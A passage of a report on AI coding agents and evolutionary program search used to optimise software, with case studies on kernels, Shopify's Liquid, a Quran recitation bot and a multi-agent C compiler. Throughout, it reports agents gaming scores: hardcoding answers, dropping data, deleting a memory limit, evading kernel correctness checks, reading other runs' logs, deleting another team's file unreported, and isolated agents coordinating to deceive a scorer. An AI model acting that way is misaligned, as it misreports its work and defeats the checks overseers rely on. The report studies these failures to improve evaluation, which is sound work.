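where b is the whole part of i/P and o is the remainder. Suppose eight experts have loads 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and there are four GPUs. The first four experts go to GPUs 0 to 3 and the next four go back from 3 to 0, giving every GPU a load of 9. Dealing both rounds in the same direction would give loads of 12, 10, 8 and 6, for a balance factor of 0.75. A computer can calculate every position at once, without a slow loop.

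The lab's program already used a zigzag, so OpenEvolve rediscovered the main idea and implemented it more efficiently. The models are unlikely to have seen the lab's unpublished code in training. In the follow-up, ShinkaEvolve found a program that took 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times faster than the lab's. This speed-up was not typical of its runs, because its average scores on this problem were slightly below the human design's.

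### Suitable problems and common failures

Cheng and colleagues recommend this kind of search when the change is confined to a small part of the system, a program can reliably check whether two solutions are correct and which is better, and each evaluation is fast and cheap. Improving a load balancer meets these conditions, but rewriting arbitrary database queries does not, because no general method can determine whether two queries always give the same answer. They also advise against using this search where an existing mathematical solver can find the answer directly.

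Slow evaluation was a problem in one of their own tests, on compressing a language model's weights. Each evaluation had to compress the whole model, and 200 iterations took about 12 hours. The search only tuned the numbers in a human-written formula.

A language model classified the failures in 420 search records. In about a third of the failures, the program did not run or exceeded a limit. In roughly half, the programs ran but the search stalled, for example by renaming variables or alternating between two poor ideas. In the rest, the programs ran but were flawed, and some of these worked only on the traces used in the search or exploited gaps in the evaluator.

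The follow-up gives examples of score gaming. One expert-placement program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert. In a problem about sending data between cloud regions, a program cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. Another deleted the variable that stored a GPU's memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running without a limit.

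The last two programs came from searches that could rewrite whole files. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend letting the model edit only marked sections at first, so that it cannot change constraints such as a memory limit. They also recommend tests meant to expose cheating, and a penalty for long programs to discourage answers tailored to particular cases.

The amount of feedback also mattered. On the spot-instance problem, cost fell by 7.7% when the feedback gave only the total cost and by 13.0% when it gave the five worst cases. It fell by only 10.2% when the feedback broke down every trace in detail, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

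### Shopify's template engine

Most companies already have a test suite and a timer, which can serve as an evaluator for their software. In March 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used these to speed up Liquid, an open-source program that fills web page templates with data such as product names. He had created Liquid in 2005, and hundreds of people had worked on it since.

Willison (2026) describes the set-up, a variant of autoresearch. The agent had a file of instructions and a script that ran Liquid's 974 unit tests and reported benchmark results. About 120 experiments led to 93 commits, which together made parsing and rendering 53% faster and reduced the number of objects created in memory by 61%.

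The gain came from dozens of small changes. One replaced a general pattern matcher with a search for single bytes, which cut parsing time by about 12%. Another stored the text of every whole number from 0 to 999, avoiding 267 conversions each time the benchmark rendered its pages, but this helps only on pages that print many small numbers. Lütke wrote that the result was "probably somewhat overfit" but contained "absolutely amazing ideas", according to Shopify's account of the tool.

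An outside programmer, jg-rp (2026), later confirmed part of the gain in *Another template tokenizer implementation* by timing the step that splits a template into pieces. It took 376 microseconds in the released version, 219 in Lütke's and 196 in jg-rp's own alternative, so the search had not found the fastest solution. But Lütke's version was faster than a method from an older release only when Ruby's optional YJIT compiler was on. The benefit depends on how a website runs Ruby.

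Another contributor, cpakman (2026), proposed a more cautious change in *Performance*, reporting an 11% speed-up from rewriting three frequently used steps. Unusual inputs still went through the old code, and the maintainers could undo each change separately. During review, cpakman found and fixed several errors in the new code, such as mishandled hyphens in tag names, and added 36 tests. A rewrite at this level can introduce errors of this kind, though Lütke's version did not necessarily contain the same ones.

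Lütke's change had apparently not reached users by June 2026. NewReleases' *gems liquid 5.12.0* does not list it among that version's changes, and Ecosyste.ms still showed 5.12.0 as the latest release in June. The maintainers had evidently not merged the change by April, because the main code that cpakman worked from that month still used the old pattern matching for tags.

Even if the agent's change is merged, it might do little for Shopify's own online shops. The agent optimised the Ruby version of Liquid, but Shopify's developer page *liquid performance patterns* says that Liquid filtering "runs in Rust", a different programming language.

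At Shopify, an engineer also used autoresearch to speed up the build of a set of interface components, which initially took 19.1 seconds. The loop kept any change that made the build faster without crashing it. Sometimes the agent did this by removing many files, and the engineer had to discard those changes by hand. The remaining changes made the build 65% faster. One of them came from the agent finding that a step was processing 580 files when only 105 needed it.

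### Finding neighbours without changing the answer

Physicists reconstruct particle paths by linking nearby points in detector data. For each point, the software must find every other point within a distance r. In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, Ju (2026) had two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, speed up this search without changing its results. The test case had 271,663 points in 12 dimensions and about 9.3 million links between neighbours.

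Ju asked Codex to write the detailed goal, including the rules for correctness. The faster program had to give the same result as a brute-force search, which compares every pair of points. Codex began the optimisation, and Claude Code continued after Codex reached a spending limit. The table shows the main steps from there, with times measured on one graphics card.

| Version | Milliseconds | Outcome |
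|---|---|---|
| Codex's last version | 360.3 | starting point |
| New arrangement of data in memory | 340.6 | kept |
| Filter using four dimensions | 315.7 | kept |
| Dimensions in a different order | 299.3 | kept for preliminary filtering |
| Grouped memory reads | 260.3 | failed a later exactness check |
| Grid with five dimensions | 408.6 | rejected |
| Threads cooperating on each search | 488.9 | rejected |
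| Repaired version | 267.8 | exact, final result |

The fastest version failed because it added numbers in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. With a limit of 1.00, the point counts as a neighbour only in the first case.

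The original tests missed this error, but Codex found it in a later audit. The repaired version uses the fast calculation only to rule out points that are too far away by a safe margin, then recalculates the rest in the standard order. This made the results exact and reduced speed by less than 3%.

In the final comparison, the new library took 299.6 milliseconds, including the time to move data to and from the graphics card. The original took 473.0 milliseconds without those transfers, which makes the new library 1.58 times as fast. On newer A100 processors it was 1.38 to 1.50 times as fast, so most of the gain was not specific to the card used in the search.

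A second Claude Code run, starting from the same Codex version, reached 207.3 milliseconds but relied on a gap in the tests. The program returns at most K neighbours per point and must keep the nearest if there are more. The new code skipped the necessary sorting when K was 256 or more, while the tests covered only values up to 64. The results were still exact on the physics data, where K was 1,000 and points had an average of 34 neighbours, but they could be wrong on denser data. Comparing the results with brute force was an independent check, but it could reveal errors only in the cases the agents chose to test.

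The study doesn't show which approach is best, because Ju did not compare the agents with other optimisation methods and the two Claude Code runs had very different amounts of time.

### From benchmark to deployment

The fidelity of a simulator or benchmark is how closely its results match those of the working system. A search mainly needs the simulator or benchmark to rank programs correctly. A simulator that overestimates every program's running time by 10% will still rank them correctly, but one that omits a delay affecting only some programs may not. For example, a database simulator that Cheng and colleagues used assumes that every operation takes the same time, so it can't show whether a schedule handles slow operations well.

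Another limitation of the spot-instance simulator is that its availability records stay the same whatever the policy does. But if many customers adopted the same policy, they would compete for the same machines and change when those machines were available.

Even an accurate benchmark may cover only a small part of the system. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the new total, as a fraction of the old, is

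1 − p + p/s.

Suppose a server pauses once a minute to rearrange its experts. Cutting the pause from 19.6 to 3.7 milliseconds makes the rearrangement about five times faster but saves less than 0.03% of the server's time.

Timing also depends on the surrounding software. In Ju's study, the same code on the same graphics card took 360 milliseconds in the first Claude Code run and 308 in the second, possibly because of different software versions. That difference is larger than the gain from any single change in the table. Cheng and colleagues advise isolating timing tests from other work and using the median of several measurements when scores vary.

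Varied workloads and held-out traces can reveal programs that work only under the conditions used in the search. Cheng and colleagues report that a search using a single pattern of spot availability produced policies that did worse on other patterns. The evidence in the follow-up's appendix is less clear. It reports similar results and the same ranking of policies whether searches used 3% of the training traces or all of them.

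Varied workloads and held-out traces cannot reveal what the simulator leaves out. To find such omissions, Cheng and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with a quick cost estimate, then using more detailed simulators and finally the real system. They report no live test of the spot-instance policy or the expert-placement program. Google did test AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula in such stages before using it in its data centres.

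## GPU kernels and recitation data: scores raised without the intended work

A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of small calculations at the same time, and a kernel is a program that runs on it. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, comes with kernels for common operations such as multiplying matrices. A skilled programmer can often get faster code by writing one kernel for several operations in a row, because the GPU then doesn't have to store each intermediate result in memory and read it back. Few people have this skill, so several groups have built agents to write kernels.

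### How a kernel gets its score

Most of these groups test their agents on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. *CudaForge* (2025), a paper on one such agent, describes them as 100 basic operations, 100 short combinations of operations and 50 whole networks. Each task includes a PyTorch program that serves as the reference. The evaluator runs the reference and the new kernel on the same inputs and compares their outputs. It allows a small difference for rounding. A kernel that passes then receives a score for speed:

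speedup = running time of the reference / running time of the kernel.

A high speedup can reflect a slow reference as well as a fast kernel. For example, multiplying a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along its diagonal, by an n by n matrix takes only n² multiplications, because each row of the second matrix is scaled by one number. A general routine does n³. A kernel that uses this shortcut will be far faster than a reference that doesn't, although any competent programmer would have used it too.

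### Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels in Nvidia's CUDA language. Language models first translated each PyTorch program into a working kernel. The system then tried to make the kernel faster with a population search, in which it gave the models up to five earlier kernels, ordered by speed, and prompted them for new ones.

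Sakana AI claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Most of the results in its technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), were far lower. The report listed kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 times among those 186 and 1.34 times across all tasks. The speedups above 50 times came from particular operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

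Within days, other programmers found they could not reproduce the gains. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in Sakana AI's code. The company then apologised and said that a memory flaw in the evaluation code had allowed some kernels to avoid the correctness check, and that the system could also exploit weaknesses in the tasks themselves. Before the announcement, the company had discarded some results because kernels were reusing answers left over from an earlier PyTorch run, but it had missed the other exploits.

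In September 2025, the team published a corrected study with an improved system, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues). The system's average speedup on the 200 easier KernelBench tasks was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when the team excluded the flawed tasks. Some kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with false speedups of 50x to 120x. A few such results can raise an average substantially. If 59 tasks have a speedup of 1.49x and one has a false speedup of 100x, the average is 3.13x, while the median is still 1.49x.

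METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found about 40 problematic tasks in KernelBench. Some had outputs so small that rounding errors could outweigh them, making comparison with the reference unreliable. In others, the output barely changed from one random input to the next, so a kernel could pass without doing the full calculation. Some reference programs were needlessly slow. The benchmark also tested each kernel on only one input configuration. For very short calculations, launching the kernel could take longer than running it.

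### Harder tests and smaller gains

Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting states and measures its speed in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust a network's weights. KernelBench's developers made similar repairs to their own benchmark. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes more varied random inputs, better numerical checks and problems large enough that launch time no longer dominates the measured runtime.

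Developers who train models on kernel tasks have also reduced the reward for implausible speedups. *CUDA Agent* (2026) replaced the raw speedup with a few fixed reward values, from −1 for a failure to 3 for clearly beating both standard and compiled PyTorch. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a reward that stops growing at a speedup of 3. With such a cap, a false speedup of 100 earns no more than a real speedup of 3, but a false speedup of 3 still earns the full reward.

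Another precaution is to inspect the winning code before counting its speed. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) did this with Sakana AI's published archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that had passed the original tests. They rejected any kernel that gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch's own routines, then moved on to the next fastest.

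The gains that survive stricter checks are useful but much smaller than those announced in 2025. On robust-kbench, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on the forward pass, with smaller gains on the backward pass. The speedups from AlphaEvolve's kernels and those of Ju's agents also held outside the search, but both were less than twofold. Redko and colleagues' agents did worse with rare languages and unusual input sizes.

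### Reciting the Quran to a bot

The kernel evaluators contained mistakes. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, by contrast, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when the score is almost entirely accurate and they can't change it, but they can see the answers. The task came from the team's own product, a Telegram bot that helps people memorise the Quran. Speech recognition software turns a user's recording into an imperfect transcript. A program must then work out which verses the user recited and which words belong to each verse, and reject recordings that aren't recitation.

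The score added up three kinds of error, with lower scores being better:

score = detection error + splitting error + rejection error.

Detection error measures how far the program's verses differ from the correct ones. Splitting error is the share of words the program places in the wrong verse, and rejection error is the share of non-recitations it fails to reject. The agents started with a program that rejected everything, which scored 2. Four of the 258 recordings were not recitation.

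The experiment compared Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, with OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. The agents could edit only their own program, and the scoring code was read-only. But the score came from the same 258 recordings every time, and the failure report printed the correct verse numbers whenever the program got them wrong.

| Run | Best score | Experiments | Hardcoded verse numbers |
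|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 41 |

The last column needs no human judgement. Every verse has a six-digit number, so the researchers counted the distinct six-digit numbers written into each final program.

All six runs arrived at much the same method. The programs standardised the spelling, used short word sequences to find the right chapter, and then aligned the transcript with the text. After 13 experiments, by which point all the Claude Code runs had stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, scoring 0.026 to 0.044. It then added special cases for the remaining failures. One of its programs had a rule matching a single garbled transcript to the correct verse. Claude Code refused to add rules for individual recordings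 and called its remaining failures "structurally unwinnable".

Codex had not broken the rules. Its instructions were to keep any change that improved the score and to prefer simpler code only when two solutions were equally good. A memorised answer improved the score, so Codex kept it.

The correct answers themselves scored about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels, and two of the Codex scores were better than that. AlphaEvolve's impossibly good result on the triangle problem had similarly revealed an evaluator error.

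### The same task with held-out recordings

The researchers then repeated the experiment with four changes. They gave the agents 151 recordings and held back 107 for a final test. They removed the correct answers from the failure report, told both agents about the held-out test, and ran each search in a fresh copy of the project.

The team used fresh copies because information had leaked between earlier runs. In an early attempt, Codex used the project's shared version history to read earlier logs and a Claude Code run's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved unrequested notes for "future runs". The team discarded the contaminated attempts and reran them.

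| Run | Score in the search | Held-out score | Held-out score without rejection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0.1534 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0.1306 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0.0869 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0451 | 0.5882 | 0.0882 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.0793 |

None of the final programs contained hardcoded verse numbers. Codex still overfitted the search recordings, since two of its programs scored about ten times worse on the held-out ones. But its general method worked well. With rejection error excluded, Codex did better than Claude Code on the held-out recordings, averaging 0.085 against 0.121, although Askarbekuly and colleagues had predicted that its solutions would not carry over. The ranking is uncertain because each agent had only three runs and their best runs tied.

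Wrongly accepting one recording that was not recitation accounts for 0.5 of the 0.5882 score, because the held-out set had only two such recordings. The experiment also can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorisation, since hiding the answers made memorising them harder and the held-out test made it useless.

The best program now runs in the bot. It scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the program that the team had developed by hand over several months. Most of this roughly tenfold difference comes from one non-recitation that the older program accepted, which added 0.5 to its score. Without rejection error, the scores are 0.079 and 0.260, a little over a threefold improvement. Even that figure may be somewhat generous, because the older program was never designed for this score and the team used held-out results to choose the winner.

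### How often agents cheat

Codex memorised answers in every run of the first experiment and Claude Code never did, although both had the same instructions and incentive. Claude models do sometimes try to game a score, though. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark.

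Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on a wider range of tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
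| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counted three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This definition is broader than score gaming in a search, so a cheating rate of 4% doesn't mean that 4% of an agent's improvements are false.

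Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

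The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating differently, as an action that goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. Codex's memorised verses might not count as cheating under this definition, since no rule forbade them, although they arguably undermined the goal in Gray Swan's sense.

The wording of the task can also change the result. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked an earlier version of Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it did so in none of five attempts. A clear rule is worth writing, but it only covers behaviour that its writer anticipated.

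### Errors, tampering and visible answers

A score can be misleading when the evaluator contains an error, or when the agent can alter the evaluator or see the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that scoring should capture the evaluator's intent and resist subversion. The first version of the recitation experiment met most of that standard, but its score still rewarded memorisation.

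An error in the evaluator has to be found and corrected. Varied inputs, exact arithmetic and a close look at any surprisingly high score all help. Making the evaluator read-only doesn't help, and neither does using held-out data scored by the same faulty rule. It is hard to know when the last serious error has been removed, as Sakana AI discovered after it had already removed one exploit. Testing a kernel on more inputs also can't prove that it is correct for every possible input.

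To prevent tampering, developers can run the evaluator where neither the agent nor the code it submits can change it. The submitted code is a risk because a kernel has to run to be tested, and a flaw in the surrounding software may then give it access to the evaluator's memory. Isolation can also fail in unexpected places, such as the shared version history in the recitation experiment. Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the scorer.

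Where answers are visible, the remedy is a held-out test and feedback that doesn't reveal the answers. These measures left the recitation agents with 107 fewer recordings to learn from and less detailed feedback. A held-out test also becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to choose between programs.

A held-out test may not reveal memorisation. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hardcode answers or edit the test files. Held-out tests did little to improve detection of such cheating, but a language model that reviewed the solutions was very good at spotting clear cases. A program that combines a sound method with a few memorised answers can pass both visible and held-out tests.

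Reviewing a whole search is harder than reviewing a finished program. Meta's HackBench contains records of 169 research runs that include cheating, which in most of the runs was inserted by the researchers. A run had 264 commands on average, and typically only one was a cheat. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports that Claude Opus 5, the best model at finding the cheats, reached an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. F1 combines the share of cheats that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. If both were 65%, the model would miss about a third of the cheats, and about a third of its flags would be wrong.

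Even a cheat that the evaluator catches can affect later proposals if it stays in the search history. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents and told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third cheated before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. These results suggest removing gamed solutions from the record as well as rejecting them. Other failures are worth keeping, because a shared record of failures helped Ning and colleagues' agents avoid wasted trials.

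## Programs built against a test suite

Shopify's agent had to keep 974 tests passing while it made Liquid faster. When nobody has written the program yet, passing the tests can itself be the goal. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. With n tests, the score of a program x is

score(x) = (t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + tₙ(x)) / n,

where tᵢ(x) is 1 if x passes test i and 0 if it fails. The agent starts at or near 0 and adds and repairs features until the score reaches 1.

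A large test suite guides a search much better than the two or three visible tests in Lyu and colleagues' programming problems, because each new feature typically makes a few more tests pass and each failure points to something specific to fix.

Hill climbing on this score would keep a change that fixes five tests and breaks two. Users rely on the features that already work, so software teams often apply a stricter rule and accept a change only if every test that passed before still passes. They call a newly broken feature a regression.

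### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A C compiler turns code in the C language into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes how 16 copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch. The agents worked for two weeks, through nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust.

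The model calls cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line of the finished program. The agents generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 per line, so most of their output was reasoning, commands and discarded code. They had no internet access and could use no outside code except Rust's standard library.

Each agent had its own isolated copy of the project. A short script started a new session whenever the last one ended, so the work never waited for a person. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control software forced the second to choose again. After working on the task, the agent merged its changes with everyone else's and removed the file. Most agents picked whatever seemed the most obvious next problem. A few had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, speeding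 up the compiler, criticising its design or writing documentation.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on the evaluator. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests whenever he noticed the agents repeating a mistake. He also kept the test reports to a few lines, because long logs would have filled the agents' context.

The agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, so Carlini added a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, which let it notice when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, and 16 random samples of 10% together cover about 81% of a suite.

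### Breaking up the Linux kernel

Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent worked on compiling a different real program, such as the databases SQLite and Redis. This division stopped working with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was a single giant task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

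Carlini got round this by using GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a trusted source of correct results (an oracle). A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection of the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had built. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. Halving the number of possible files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. The agents could now fix different bugs in different files, because each test checked Claude's compiler on only some of the files.

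Some pairs of files worked individually but failed together. If Claude's compiler builds a random tenth of the files, it includes any given pair only about once in 100 builds, so finding these pairs took a separate search.

### What compiled and what stayed broken

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled SQLite, Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

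On x86, however, Claude's compiler needed help from GCC to build Linux, because Linux starts up there with 16-bit code that must fit in 32 kilobytes, and Claude's compiler produced more than 60. The agents had also begun an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but these were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Claude's compiler also failed to compile some projects.

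Even with every optimisation switched on, Claude's compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with every optimisation switched off. One agent had the job of making the compiled code more efficient, but a test that checks only a program's output can't detect that the program is slow.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison reports that Lattner was generally impressed and called it "a competent textbook implementation". A textbook implementation is what one would expect from a model trained on many descriptions of compilers. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look up an existing compiler, but they could still use what the model had learned in training.

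Progress slowed as the compiler grew. Near the end, new features and fixes often broke something that already worked. Carlini added automatic checks to keep such changes out. He also tried hard to fix several of the remaining faults but did not fully succeed.

A larger program is harder to improve, even for an equally skilled agent, probably because each change has more working features it could break. Suppose a change has a 0.1% chance of breaking any given feature, independently of the rest. It would then break at least one feature about 10% of the time in a program with 100 features, 63% with 1,000, and 95% with 3,000. Strict checks keep the current program from getting worse, but they don't make good candidates more common.

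The limit also depended on the model. Carlini had given the same task to earlier versions of Claude. One of them, Opus 4.5, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, so a high test score did not reliably show that the compiler was useful.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

GCC could supply a correct result for almost any C program the agents chose. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisations Epoch AI and METR, gives agents a similar source of correct results for 25 existing programs. METR (2026) published preliminary results in April, and the full benchmark followed in June.

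The agent has to rebuild a command-line program without seeing its source code. It can run the original on any input, read the documentation and study some example tests. Epoch AI scores the new program on hundreds or thousands of tests. Its output must match the original's exactly, including error messages, so the agent has to reproduce the original's bugs too. The agent can check its work against the visible tests as often as it likes, but Epoch AI holds out an average of 34% of the tests. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test.

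An agent could cheat by calling the original program or storing a table of known answers. To prevent this, scoring runs in a separate environment without the original program and uses held-out tests that a stored table would not cover. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports first results of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the tested models could reliably rebuild small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers. When a model failed on a harder program, it typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

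One of the most impressive results was a rebuild of gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild it without AI. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best rebuilt versions failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command for changing dates, so strictly they did not solve the task.

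Accounts of the largest programs differ. The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the largest of three size groups. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes the MirrorCode paper's report that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. The accounts may use different thresholds for success, since Epoch AI also describes gotree as rebuilt. Across all runs, models produced at least one perfect version of 17 of the 25 programs, and at least one version that passed over 99% of tests for four more. The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

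Lines of code are a rough measure of difficulty. The program qsv_select only selects and reorders a table's columns, but Clark lists it at 87,000 lines, presumably because the count covers the larger toolkit it belongs to.

The models had probably seen many of the original programs in training. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs with no such signs and failed to rebuild others that had them. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though it may have helped with some.

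Epoch AI's current leaderboard is harder. It drops the small programs, requires each of the other 15 in two languages, including the less common Ada, and allows ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Its scores are not comparable with those from June.

### The last few per cent

Results for newer models are available from a similar benchmark with 200 programs. Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) gives these figures for November 19:

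| Model | Fully rebuilt | Passed at least 95% of tests | Average share of tests passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 38 | 127 | 87.8% | $46.82 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 130 | 87.0% | $42.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 100 | 85.4% | $11.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 92 | 85.3% | $2.87 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 82 | 83.7% | $17.66 |

The models pass similar shares of the tests on average but differ widely in how many programs they complete. A complete program has to pass every test, so small differences in reliability have a large effect, just as small risks of breaking a feature add up in a large compiler. The effect would be larger if tests failed independently, but one missing feature can cause many tests to fail at once.

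The share of programs that Claude models rebuilt completely has risen quickly, from 2% for Fable 5 to 7% for Fable 5.1 and 19% for Fable 5.2. Cheaper models may still be better value for easy programs. GPT-6.1 Sol's runs cost about $96 for each program it completed, compared with about $246 for Fable 5.2, although Sol probably completed only the easiest ones.

Opus 4.7, which led MirrorCode in June, completed none of the ProgramBench programs. The two benchmarks use different programs and run agents under very different conditions. ProgramBench stops a run after six hours or 1,000 steps, and Opus 4.7 used less than an hour on average. MirrorCode allowed most of its original runs a billion tokens with no time limit, and gave the agent visible tests. A score on either benchmark therefore depends on the budget and the feedback as well as the model.

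### Decompiled video games

Hobbyists have long tried to recover the source code of old video games from the finished programs, which players can run but not easily read or change. Volunteer teams used to need years for a single game. By October 2026, many hobbyists were using AI agents for this, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. That month the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced it was closing because AI had ruined the community side of the work.

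TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that decompilation suits agents because software can check the result against the original. In the strictest version, the agent writes source code for one function, compiles it with the compiler the game's developers used, and compares the resulting machine code with the original byte by byte. The share of matching instructions can guide the search. A perfect match is stronger evidence than passing any number of tests, because identical machine code behaves identically on every input.

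Matching a game's compiled bytes does not recover the source code its developers wrote. Compiling usually discards comments and variable names, and different source code can produce the same bytes. For example, a compiler may turn both "x + x" and "2 * x" into the same instruction. An agent can therefore match a game perfectly with code that is hard to understand or modify. People still have to judge whether the code is readable.

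### What maintainers would merge

Carlini, who used to look for security flaws in companies' products, warns that it is easy to "see tests pass and assume the job is done". In March 2026, METR published a study of how often that assumption fails. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The agent is given a description of a problem and proposes a change to the code. An automatic grader then runs tests based on those the project's developers wrote when they fixed the problem.

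METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

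The maintainers approved only 68% of those human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the AI approval rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% approval rate, for example, has an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

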